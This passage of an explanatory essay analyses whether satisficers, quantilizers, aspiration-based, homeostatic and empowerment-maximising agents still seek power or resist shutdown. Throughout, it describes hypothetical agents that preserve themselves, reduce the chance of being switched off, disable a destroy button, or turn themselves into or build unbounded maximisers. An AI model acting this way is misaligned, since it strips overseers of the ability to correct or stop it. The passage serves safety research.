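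Because the agent searches in a fixed order, the outcomes' labels affect its choice. Suppose shutdown and outcome 4 are both acceptable, and we swap their utilities. The agent still examines shutdown first and takes it. Its choice depends on the search order as well as the utilities, so Turner and Tadepalli's general result doesn't cover it.

An agent that examines shutdown last does the opposite, and shuts down only if nothing else is acceptable:

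| Acceptable outcomes (k) | Turner's satisficer shuts down | Simon's satisficer shuts down, examining shutdown first | Simon's satisficer shuts down, examining shutdown last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |

If Simon's satisficer examines the outcomes in a new random order each time, it makes the same choices as Turner's, because each acceptable outcome is equally likely to come first. If it happens to examine them from best to worst, it makes the same choices as a maximiser.

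We therefore can't generally predict whether a satisficer will comply with a shutdown request unless we also know the order in which it considers its options. A designer might try to make the agent consider complying first. But an agent in the middle of a task may first think of ways to continue it, and if one of them is good enough, it won't consider shutting down.

Even an agent that considers shutdown first may stop accepting it. Simon suggested that an agent's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. If the level rises until only one outcome is acceptable, the agent shuts down in 1/6 of assignments, as a maximiser does.

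A satisficer may also come to value having more time. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for a house seller who knows the probabilities of future offers. On any day, it equals the price the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller must accept whatever comes on the last day. The best acceptance price is 0.5 with one day left after today, 0.625 with two and about 0.70 with three. This seller would pay up to 0.125 to have two days left instead of one. A seller with a fixed acceptance price of 0.5 would accept an offer of 0.6 immediately, and so has no use for another day. Simon thought real sellers would rarely have the information for this calculation, and would start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in.

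Simon also suggested that an agent could judge each choice by two pay-offs: the immediate benefit and the position the choice leaves the agent in for later choices, such as how much it has saved. The agent could set a minimum for each. In the three-door example, if it required a position with at least two outcomes still open, it would reject door one whatever its utilities. If it required three, it would also reject the small room, leaving only the large one.

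## Can a limited goal still call for unlimited resources?

A satisficer that requires at least two open outcomes seeks power because it needs power to meet that minimum. A limited goal can also lead to power-seeking without such a requirement, if more resources always make success a little more certain. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it still gains more by checking the count than by stopping.

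### Three ways to limit a goal

Whether such an agent ever stops depends on what the limit applies to. People often confuse three designs:

- **Capped utility.** Utility rises with each paperclip up to ten and then stays flat. The agent still maximises expected utility.
- **A threshold on expected utility.** Utility rises with every paperclip, without limit, but the agent accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 9.
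- **A threshold on the probability of success.** The agent accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of making ten paperclips.

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of failing and making no paperclips, and otherwise makes exactly ten. Each extra unit of resources, such as a spare machine or a better sensor, halves the chance of failure. The agent could also gamble on a new process that will probably produce nothing.

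| Plan | Chance of at least ten paperclips | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Use no extra resources | 90% | 9 |
| Use one extra unit | 95% | 9.5 |
| Use five extra units | 99.7% | 9.97 |
| Gamble on a 1% chance of 10,000 paperclips | 1% | 100 |

The agent with capped utility rejects the gamble because it values 10,000 paperclips no more than ten. But it never stops gathering resources, because each extra unit raises its chance of success. The first unit adds 5 percentage points, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and the gains never reach zero. An agent that assigns 1 to success and 0 to failure, and maximises the expected value, behaves the same way. Simon's two pay-offs therefore limit what an agent gathers only if the agent also stops searching at some point.

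The agent that is content with 95% can stop after one unit, but the threshold doesn't require it to. If it could use anywhere from 0 to 20 units and picked at random among the acceptable plans, it would use 10.5 on average.

The agent with a threshold on expected utility accepts all four plans. It needs no extra resources, but it would also accept a gamble that fails 99% of the time.

A very strict probability threshold can be almost as demanding as maximisation. Suppose an agent starts with a 10% chance of failure. If each unit of resources halves the remaining chance, the agent needs only 17 units to be 99.9999% sure of success. If n units instead divide the original 10% by n + 1, the agent needs one unit to reach 95% but 99,999 units to reach 99.9999%.

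A penalty on resource use can also stop the capped maximiser. If each unit lowers its utility by as much as a 0.1-point fall in its chance of success would, it stops after six units. The designer has to add this penalty, because the cap on paperclips doesn't include one.

The three designs also differ in how much they resist being switched off. Suppose the 10% chance of failure comes entirely from people switching the agent off early. An agent that requires a 90% chance of success can leave the off switch alone, but one that requires 95% must cut the chance of being switched off early from 10% to 5%, and the capped maximiser will keep reducing it. Once the paperclips exist, the capped maximiser still has a reason to stay on and guard them.

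These differences don't appear in the original three-door example because every move works. Suppose instead that door one always leads to shutdown, but the agent's last move fails 10% of the time in the small room and 5% of the time in the large one. A failed move gives the agent nothing it wants. Suppose also that four of the six outcomes reach the cap. In two-thirds of assignments, shutdown is one of those four, and a capped maximiser chooses it because only shutdown is certain. In the other third, it always takes the large room. Wanting certainty can therefore lead an agent to accept shutdown, but only if shutdown reaches the cap.

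### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

The philosopher and AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a threshold on expected utility offers little protection if an agent can rewrite itself. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, compares two situations that differ only in whether an agent maximises some utility U or satisfices for it:

E(U, given a maximiser of U) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer of U)

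Unlike a satisficer, a maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility. So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the details until then. If the plan is complicated, rewriting itself may be easier. Armstrong concluded that, unless designers find a very good way to rule this out, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

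The title claims more than the argument proves. A satisficer whose current plan meets its threshold has no reason either to change or to resist changing. Its behavior depends on which acceptable plan it finds first, as with Simon's satisficer. Armstrong's premise that rewriting is easy makes rewriting a likely plan to find, but that premise concerns the agent's abilities and search, and the inequality doesn't establish it.

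A satisficer sometimes has a positive reason to become a maximiser. A reader called BruceyB imagined Sally, who wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9, so she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser, she would hold out for the 10 and expect 9, so she can meet her threshold only by becoming a maximiser.

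Sally's problem comes from judging each choice separately. If she could commit to a whole plan before the coin toss, she would choose to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. She would then act like a maximiser in this game, but only because no other plan is good enough. With a threshold of 8.5, both plans would be acceptable.

The argument works less well for the other two designs. An agent that maximises the number of paperclips would take the 1% gamble in the table, so neither the capped agent nor the agent that requires a 95% chance of success would hand over to it. But the agent with the 95% requirement could accept a successor that maximises the probability of success, and that successor would never stop gathering resources. The capped agent is already a maximiser, so it has nothing to gain by becoming one.

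Preventing self-modification wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could build a separate maximiser. Other readers thought this was the more serious danger, since the new machine might keep working after its builder was satisfied. One also suggested that a satisficer might make modest requests instead of trying to take over the world, because a takeover attempt would provoke opposition. This is plausible if modest requests would be enough, but otherwise it gives no protection.

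Another proposal was to require that the agent's expected utility never fall below the threshold again. Commenters on Armstrong's post pointed out that, once satisfied, the agent could blind itself or switch itself off so that no bad news could lower its expectations. This limited goal would favour shutdown, but it would also make the agent useless for looking after anything.

### Sampling from plans that people trust

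Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how far its choices can depart from ordinary behaviour. It starts with a base distribution over plans, such as the probability that a person would choose each one. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks a plan at random from that fraction according to the base probabilities. When q is 1, it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the plans in that distribution.

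The safety guarantee follows from how the agent samples. It never picks a plan outside the best fraction. The plans inside that fraction originally had a total probability of q, so the agent divides each probability by q to make them add up to 1. No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If 1% of base plans seek power and q is 0.1, the quantilizer seeks power at most 10% of the time, and reaches 10% only if every power-seeking plan is in the best tenth.

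The same limit applies to harm that the utility function leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's result that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01. No other strategy with the same limit on costs achieves a higher expected utility.

This also partly answers Armstrong. Building a maximiser may be a good way to reach a threshold, but a quantilizer rarely builds one if such plans are rare in its base distribution. If one base plan in a million builds a maximiser, a quantilizer with q of 0.1 chooses such a plan with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

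The protection depends on the base distribution. Suppose people ask an agent in the three-door example to shut down, and the base distribution describes a cooperative worker who takes door one 95% of the time and ends up in each of the other five outcomes 1% of the time. Averaging over all 720 ways to assign six distinct utilities gives these results:

| Agent | Shutdown | Small room | Large room |
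|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the cooperative worker | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.02 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Quantilizer with a uniform base and any q | 17% | 33% | 50% |

A uniform base makes all six outcomes equally likely. Half of its plans lead to the large room, so when q is 0.5 the upper limit on the probability of entering that room is 100%. The general result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers quantilizers only if their base is uniform. It doesn't cover the cooperative worker's distribution, which treats shutdown differently from the other outcomes.

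A smaller q makes the agent more capable but weakens the guarantee. Suppose 98% of base plans achieve nothing, 1% succeed safely and 1% succeed by seeking power. To succeed every time, a quantilizer needs a q of 0.02, and it will then seek power half the time. The risk depends on how safe the successful plans are, because the agent selects from those.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent quantilizes repeatedly. If it makes ten separate decisions with q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but requires the agent to evaluate complete plans.

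Quantilizers also have difficulty when ordinary plans have large hidden effects, both good and bad. Suppose half of the base plans do unmeasured harm worth 1,000 and the other half do equal good. The effects cancel out on average, but a quantilizer with q of 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when hidden effects can be very bad but not very good. If the effects can be unlimited in both directions, only copying the base distribution offers any guarantee. In his post *When to use quantilization*, Carey argued that the second case better describes fully general, autonomous tasks, because actions can have complex effects far into the future.

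Carey also compared quantilizers with other agents on three modified video games and simulations, in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In all three, agents trained to maximise the score exploited it, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard. But the quantilizers clearly beat simple imitation only in the hopping-robot task, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

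People can't write down a distribution of all the plans they trust, so a natural substitute is a model trained to predict human behaviour. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes drawing many plans from such a model and keeping the best. This takes about 1/q draws, or roughly a thousand when q is 0.001. The main risk it discusses is that the model may produce exceptionally good plans by imitating an unusual source. For example, a model asked for the work of an excellent biologist might imitate a deceptive AI system posing as one.

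Developers of language models have used a looser form of this restraint. They train a model to earn reward but penalise it for departing from a base model, as measured by the KL divergence. The penalty depends on the average logarithm of how much more likely each choice has become, so making a one-in-a-million plan certain incurs a penalty of only about 14 units, which a large enough reward could outweigh. A quantilizer with q of 0.1 could never raise the plan's probability above one in 100,000. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the KL penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted agent's actions.

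Whether a quantilizer tries to survive depends largely on its base distribution. If actions drawn from the base nearly always comply with shutdown, the quantilizer's actions will too, as long as q isn't too small. But people generally try to stay alive, so a base learned from human behaviour may include plans for self-preservation even if the quantilizer's utility function gives it no reason to survive.

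### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig and several collaborators have worked on agents whose target has an upper limit as well as a lower one. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* introduces the simplest version, in which the agent makes the expected value of some quantity equal to a number that people choose. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends this to ranges and to several quantities at once. For example, an agent might have to buy ten apples or oranges in total, at no more than €1 each.

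When the goal concerns one quantity, the agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach from each state. It then picks an action by any method. If that action would overshoot the target, the agent mixes in another that undershoots it. To make ten paperclips on average, it could toss a coin between an action that leads to 14 and one that leads to 6. After the toss, it remembers which total it is now aiming for, so its later choices preserve the average. Dima and colleagues prove that this works whenever the target is achievable, provided the agent has an accurate model of a finite environment and never returns to an earlier state.

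If the range extends up to the highest achievable value, the agent starts as a kind of satisficer. In later states its range may shrink and exclude the maximum, so it avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does. A range that excludes the maximum from the start also rules out handing control to a maximiser, which would overshoot the range.

A target for the average still permits extreme plans. A plan with a 1% chance of building a machine that makes 1,000 paperclips, and a 99% chance of making none, also averages ten. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that reduce the variation in the total. Designers can also limit the probabilities of particular events, such as by requiring at least a 90% chance of success and at most a 1% chance of some harm. Such a limit could cover disabling the off switch, if the designers thought to include it and the agent's model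 could recognise it.

Many actions can meet the same target, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues consider random choice a useful safeguard in itself, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This works against rare kinds of harm but not when most of the acceptable plans involve seeking power, as the quantilizer with a uniform base shows.

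Another of their criteria penalises having many options. The "disordering potential" of a state measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from there. In the three-door example, this is the logarithm of the number of outcomes behind a door, so it is 0 for shutdown, about 0.69 for the small room and 1.10 for the large one. Dima and colleagues make actions with lower scores more likely, but advise against simply minimising the score because extreme minimisation has its own dangers. If all three doors can meet the target and no other criterion matters, their formula at its simplest setting gives the doors weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The agent then shuts down 55% of the time, chooses the small room 27% of the time and the large room 18%. This reverses the usual order only because the designers added a criterion that penalises options.

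Without this criterion, an agent that aims for a range may or may not need to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent must make ten paperclips on average and has a 20% chance of being shut down before it makes any. It can reduce the chance of shutdown, or it can accept the risk and aim for 12.5 paperclips if it keeps running. The second option works because the target is an average. An agent that needs a 95% chance of making ten must reduce the chance of shutdown, because making more paperclips in the other 80% of cases doesn't make it more likely to reach ten.

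### Agents that can have too much

A homeostatic agent tries to keep something near a set level, as a thermostat does with temperature. If it wants ten paperclips and its loss is the squared difference from ten, having twelve is as bad as having eight. It therefore has a reason to avoid a surplus, whereas an agent with capped utility is indifferent to one.

But homeostasis limits only the quantities that have a set level, so the agent may still want unlimited equipment for keeping the number at ten. Suppose it makes ten on average, with random errors that give an expected loss of 2, and each extra machine halves that loss. The agent will always want another machine, for the same reason as the capped maximiser. If it also has a set level of one machine, and any difference from that level adds its square to the loss, it stops at one. Its total expected loss is then 1, compared with 3 for no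 machines and 1.5 for two.

Some researchers in reinforcement learning define a homeostatic reward as the reduction in an agent's unmet needs. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a limit on this kind of reward prevents an agent from exploiting it. The agents had three needs, for new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. An agent's drive was the sum of the squared needs, initially 0.75, and its reward at each step was the fall in drive. The rewards over a whole run add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the agent can never earn more than 0.75 from its needs.

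Metoyer placed the agents in a small grid world where they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for which they earned a separate reward. Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero. Agents without this action learned the task in 71 of 80 runs, compared with 2 of 80 for agents with it. In a second task, agents without the action succeeded in all 20 runs, and agents with it failed in all 20.

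In all 200 layouts of each task that Metoyer checked, completing the task could earn more than the 0.75 available without completing it. The best plan was to reset the needs once or twice and still reach the goal, but the agents' training algorithm failed to find it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, every run in the first task succeeded again. Limiting the reward therefore removed the incentive to collect relief for ever, but didn't ensure that the agents learned to complete the task.

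Whether a homeostatic agent has an incentive to survive depends on how its rewards are added up over time. Under Metoyer's needs-based reward without discounting, an agent that has reduced all its needs to zero can't gain anything by continuing, because any reward it later earns by relieving a need only makes up for the loss when that need grew.

An agent that gains a point for every step it spends near a set level has a reason to run for as long as possible. An agent that instead loses points for every step away from that level may even prefer shutdown, if shutdown stops the losses. A thermostat whose score depends on the room's temperature even after shutdown has a reason to stay on unless another thermostat will take over.

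## What does an agent do if it values only its own options?

The limited goals in the last section all gave the agent something to bring about, such as ten paperclips or a steady temperature. An empowerment maximiser instead heads for whichever situation lets its actions most affect what it later observes. Keeping its options open is therefore its aim, rather than a means to something else as it is for other agents.

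Klyubin and colleagues proposed the measure as a common scale for resources that seem unrelated. A high concentration of sugar lets a bacterium that feeds on it live longer and reach more places where it could reproduce. Higher status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Othello players had similarly already found that a player with more available moves is usually better off.

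### Measuring options in bits

The number of actions available to an agent would be a poor measure of its options, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues instead treat the actions as messages that the agent sends through the world to its own sensors, and measure its options by how much information could get through.

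Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely possibilities has 3 bits. The mutual information between an action A and a later observation S is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

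Suppose an agent moves a lamp's switch up or down with equal probability. If the lamp always matches the switch, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If the lamp matches the switch only 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers at random regardless of the switch, the mutual information is zero. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) explains that mutual information combines the variety of outcomes with the agent's control over them.

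Mutual information also depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always leaves the switch up sends no information, even if the switch works perfectly. Empowerment removes this dependence by using the mix of actions that gives the highest value:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. In n-step empowerment, A is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent observes afterward. The best mix of action sequences serves only to measure that capacity, and Salge and colleagues stress that the agent doesn't have to follow it. To make decisions, the agent calculates the empowerment of each state it could enter and heads for the state with the highest.

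In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has one result, so H(S | A) is zero and only the first term, H(S), is left. That term is largest when all the reachable observations are equally likely, which gives log₂ N for N distinguishable observations.

### The agent at the three doors

Behind door one, the agent reaches the same outcome whatever it does, so its empowerment there is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit in the small room behind door two and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in the large room behind door three, so it always takes door three.

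Only half of expected utility maximisers make that choice, and which half depends on their utilities. An empowerment maximiser has no utilities for the outcomes, so rearranging utilities among outcomes doesn't change its choice. It is certain to make that choice because its designer made options the objective, so this certainty is not evidence about agents with other objectives.

The agent also has no use for the options it gathers. On its second step it must move to outcome 4, 5 or 6, and it has no reason to prefer any of them, because its empowerment is zero in all three. If we let it wait in the large room, the room becomes a fourth thing it could observe, and its empowerment there rises to 2 bits. Leaving would reduce this to zero, so it waits forever. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an empowerment maximiser won't seek a goal that someone else has set if reaching it leaves the agent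 with few options.

If the agent could also wait outside the doors, it might not open any of them. In two steps from the starting point, it could reach any of ten places: the starting point itself, the passage behind door one, either room, or any of the six outcomes. That gives it 3.32 bits, compared with 2 bits in the large room. The agent takes door three in the original example only because it has to go through one of the doors, and it loses the fewest options by taking that one.

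### The choice of sensors

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe empowerment as measuring the options "available and visible" to an organism, so whether two actions count as different options depends on its sensors. For an agent that observes only which page is open, turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right, but the results differ if the agent also feels its hands move.

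The designer must therefore decide what the agent can sense. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats a sensor as a way to select which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. This choice does some of the work that a utility function does in other models, as variations on the three-door example show:

| What counts as a different result | Shutdown | Small room | Large room | Agent's choice |
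|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each final outcome | 0 bits | 1 | 1.58 | Large room |
| The outcome's colour (grey, red or blue) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Either room |
| Whether the agent is on | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any door |
| Three steps of observations | 0 | 3 | 4.75 | Large room |
| Three steps of observations and button presses, with buttons still available after shutdown | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 | Any door |
| The state of the world, with four possible aftermaths of shutdown | 2 | 1 | 1.58 | Shutdown |

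The second row uses the earlier colouring, in which both rooms contain red and blue outcomes. The agent still avoids shutdown but no longer prefers one room to the other. In the third row, the agent's only sensor is a light that shows whether it is running. Once the agent is in either room, the light stays on whatever the agent does, so it values the rooms no more than shutdown. It therefore has no reason to avoid shutdown here, even though its own survival is all it perceives.

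The fifth row repeats a result about utility functions. When goals could depend on every button press, shutdown was best for a third of those goals. An empowerment maximiser that counts every button press is indifferent for the same reason.

The last row returns to the agent that can choose among four aftermaths of its shutdown. Door one gives it the most influence on the state of the world. But under Klyubin and colleagues' original definition, door one is still worth 0 bits, because a machine that was shut down before the aftermath can't observe it. Their definition therefore provides a reason to treat shutdown as a single outcome, which we had to assume when counting utility functions. Many later versions of empowerment don't provide this reason, because they measure influence on states instead of observations.

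An agent can also raise its empowerment by changing its body instead of its surroundings. Klyubin and colleagues imagine a creature that lives in complete darkness. If evolution favoured empowerment and sensors took resources to maintain, the creature would lose its useless eyes. But if it could produce a flash of light, it would keep both the eyes and the flash, even if seeing the flash served no other purpose. An artificial agent free to redesign itself could similarly give itself thousands of indicator lights to switch on and off.

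### The horizon and the value of resources

An agent that looks n steps ahead gives full weight to what it could observe after n steps and ignores anything that takes longer. Suppose the outcomes in the large room lie at the end of a corridor, one extra step away. An agent that looks one step ahead after entering a room can reach only the end of the corridor, so it values the large room at 0 bits, the same as shutdown, and takes the small room. If it looks two steps ahead, it values the large room at 1.58 bits again and takes door three.

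Delay affects expected utility maximisers more gradually as a group. The share that prefers the large room falls smoothly as they become less patient, whereas all empowerment maximisers with the same horizon and sensors switch at the same point.

The horizon also affects how an agent treats a temporary pause. If it looks five steps ahead and a pause lasts ten, it can't influence anything it will observe within its horizon. Its empowerment is zero, as it would be after permanent destruction, so it has as much reason to avoid the pause as to avoid destruction. With a horizon of 20 steps, it would count what it could do after the pause. POWER, which measures how well an agent could achieve goals on average, barely changes during a brief pause if the agent is patient.

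Resources matter to this agent only if they increase the number of results it could produce and observe within its horizon. Money adds nothing if it is in an account that can't be unlocked within that horizon, and neither does a second corkscrew if the first already opens every bottle. Each doubling of the number of distinguishable results adds 1 bit, so the agent never has enough. It may also be reluctant to spend what it gathers, since a purchase is worthwhile only if it leaves the agent with more options than the money did.

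Knowledge can also be a resource. Suppose a switch in the up position turns a lamp on if the date is even and off if it is odd, and the down position does the opposite. An agent that doesn't know the date can't predict what the switch will do, so its empowerment is zero. Once it learns the date, its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues present the general result that knowing more about the state of the world never lowers average empowerment, which resembles Good's theorem about free information. This doesn't make the agent curious in general. If it already has a lot of influence in a place it barely understands, it may leave the rest unexplored.

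### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Both measures rank the three positions behind the doors in the same order because both increase with the number of final outcomes the agent can choose from. Turner and colleagues show that the rankings can differ when an agent keeps moving or cares about what happens on the way.

Their first objection is that someone has to pick the horizon, and empowerment may never converge as the horizon grows. For example, suppose an agent starts in a hall and must alternate between stepping into one of three side rooms and stepping back. After an odd number of steps it could be in any of the side rooms, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. After an even number it is always in the hall, so its empowerment is zero. POWER avoids this problem by averaging over time. For a very patient agent with uniform random utilities, POWER in the hall is 5/8, because the agent spends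 half its time there and half in its favourite side room.

The second objection is that ordinary empowerment depends only on where the agent ends up. Suppose two buildings each have two cafés and two cinemas, and a visitor has lunch and then sees a film. In the first building, each café leads to a different cinema. In the second, both cafés lead to both cinemas. In either building, the visitor can reach two places after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment is 1 bit in each case. But only the second building always lets the visitor combine the better lunch with the better film. If the utilities of the lunches and films are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best available afternoon has an average total utility of 1.33 in the second building and 1.23 in the first.

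Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the agent's influence over whole sequences of states might fix the problem in such cases. That measure would give 1 bit in the first building and 2 bits in the second. They still consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes, because it is based on how well an agent could do.

The measures also differ in how much risk they justify. Suppose an agent can either have the small room for certain or take a gamble with a 90% chance of destruction and a 10% chance of reaching a hall with n outcomes. Destruction means zero empowerment, so the gamble's expected empowerment is 0.1 × log₂ n bits. This exceeds the small room's 1 bit if the hall has more than 1,024 outcomes, in which case an agent maximising expected empowerment would take the gamble. An agent maximising POWER with uniform utilities would never take it, because even an unlimited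 hall would give it an average of only 0.55, compared with 2/3 in the small room.

### A self-preserving agent without rewards

Thomas Ringstrom designed an agent that uses empowerment to look after itself without any reward. The agent has something like a physiology, and if it fails to carry out plans that meet its needs, it enters a state it can never leave.

Designers often represent needs as rewards that add up over time. Ringstrom instead gives each need its own set of states, with its own rules for moving between them. For example, a video game might let a player carry at most 999 coins. A simple reward for collecting coins would keep growing after the player reached the limit, but a state that records the number of coins would stop at 999. The agent's other plans, such as spending the coins on a tool, can depend on this state.

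For each goal it might pursue, the agent works out a plan and predicts where and when the plan will end. From this it predicts changes in its internal states, such as its energy. It then calculates the resulting change in its empowerment, which Ringstrom calls valence, and chooses the sequence of goals with the greatest gain. If the agent can reach eight distinguishable situations now (3 bits of empowerment) and could reach 32 after a meal (5 bits), the meal has a valence of +2 bits. A plan that let it starve would reduce its empowerment to zero, for a valence of −3 bits.

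An agent that values only its own options plans ahead to avoid death, which shows that self-preservation doesn't require a reward signal. This behaviour is weaker evidence against the idea that advanced agents become expected utility maximisers, because the agent still scores its plans and picks the highest-scoring one. Its self-preservation also depends on the designer modelling death as a state with no exits and choosing an objective that favours having exits.

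The agent gathers resources more selectively. It would collect coins to buy a tool that let it do something new, but would have no reason to look for a thousandth coin it couldn't carry.

### Agents that value other people's options

An agent could instead try to increase someone else's options. Some researchers have proposed robots that maximise a person's empowerment, so that the robot helps without guessing what the person wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can either help with the goals or give the person a board of seven working switches unrelated to those goals.

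With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of the three steps. This allows 8³ = 512 sequences, or 9 bits. If the robot helps with the goals instead, the person can reach any of the four goals at any step, or none. These 13 possibilities give about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would provide the board and block every goal.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) therefore measure a person's power by the goals they could attain. For each possible goal, the robot estimates the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with later success counting for less. It raises each probability to an exponent greater than 1, adds up the results and takes the logarithm. If the exponent is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. A choice between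 two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, is worth log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits. The measure thus values reliable control more than a wide range of uncertain possibilities.

The robot then combines the power of everyone affected in a way that protects those with the least. At one setting, if two people have 1 bit of power each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing that bit. If three people have 1 bit each, raising two of them above 2 bits each would make up for the third losing theirs.

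A robot with this objective does several things that a robot maximising a person's empowerment would not. It limits the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a long list. For a person whose choices are moderately reliable, the best number of options in Heitzig and Potham's model might be six. If the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and is fairly patient, the robot asks for confirmation once before it obeys. It also makes binding commitments about how it will respond to orders, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

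This objective gives no value to the robot's own options. The robot chooses one of the three doors, and a person then chooses among the outcomes behind it. The robot takes door three because that gives the person the most outcomes to choose from. But if the person could reach four outcomes alone after the robot shut down, the robot would take door one.

A useful robot, however, has a reason to keep running. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Working buttons let the person bring about more things, but the person has less power in other respects while the robot isn't there to help. For most settings of the model, the robot disables the destroy button, because the loss would be permanent, and leaves the pause button working. It may also disable the pause button if it expects the person to use the buttons too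 often, or if its help makes too large a difference. Heitzig and Potham include protecting "its own existence and functionality" among the behaviours they expect from the robot.

Self-preservation is again a means to an end, as it was for Bostrom's agents with goals that extend into the future. The incentive for it grows as the robot becomes more helpful, so the most capable assistants would have the most reason to resist being switched off.

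The robot may also gather resources for people's benefit. In a small simulation in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), a locked door kept a person from reaching part of a grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Larger projects could give the robot more power than the people it serves have. If it did scientific research, for example, it might make discoveries that only it could understand and use.

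Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach. They recommend that the robot not maximise its objective too strictly, because the measure will probably miss something important about power. They also suggest making the robot plan as if it had a small chance of turning into an agent that acts at random or tries to reduce human power. The robot would then have a reason to help people manage without it, which would also reduce what they lose by switching it off.

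## Does active inference derive self-preservation or assume it?

An empowerment maximiser avoids shutdown because its designer made having options its objective. Active inference seems to offer a deeper explanation, because it grew out of a theory about what anything that continues to exist must do. If that theory showed that every lasting agent must resist being switched off, self-preservation would follow from continued existence, whatever else the agent wanted.

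### Starting from things that persist

The free energy principle describes what things must do if they exist, whereas many biological theories describe what things must do in order to exist (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022, *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*). On this account, a thing that lasts keeps returning to a limited set of characteristic states. A fish, for example, stays in water. A probability distribution describes how likely the thing is to be in each state, and this distribution stays the same for as long as the thing exists.

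The surprise of a state is −ln p, where p is its probability under this distribution, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A state with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11 nats, and one with a probability of 0.02 has a surprise of 3.91. A fish on land is in a very surprising state in this sense, whether or not it feels surprised.

Things therefore spend most of their time in unsurprising states, more or less by definition. Friston and colleagues call the free energy principle "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball. The free energy principle itself can't turn out to be false, though a model of a particular organism can.

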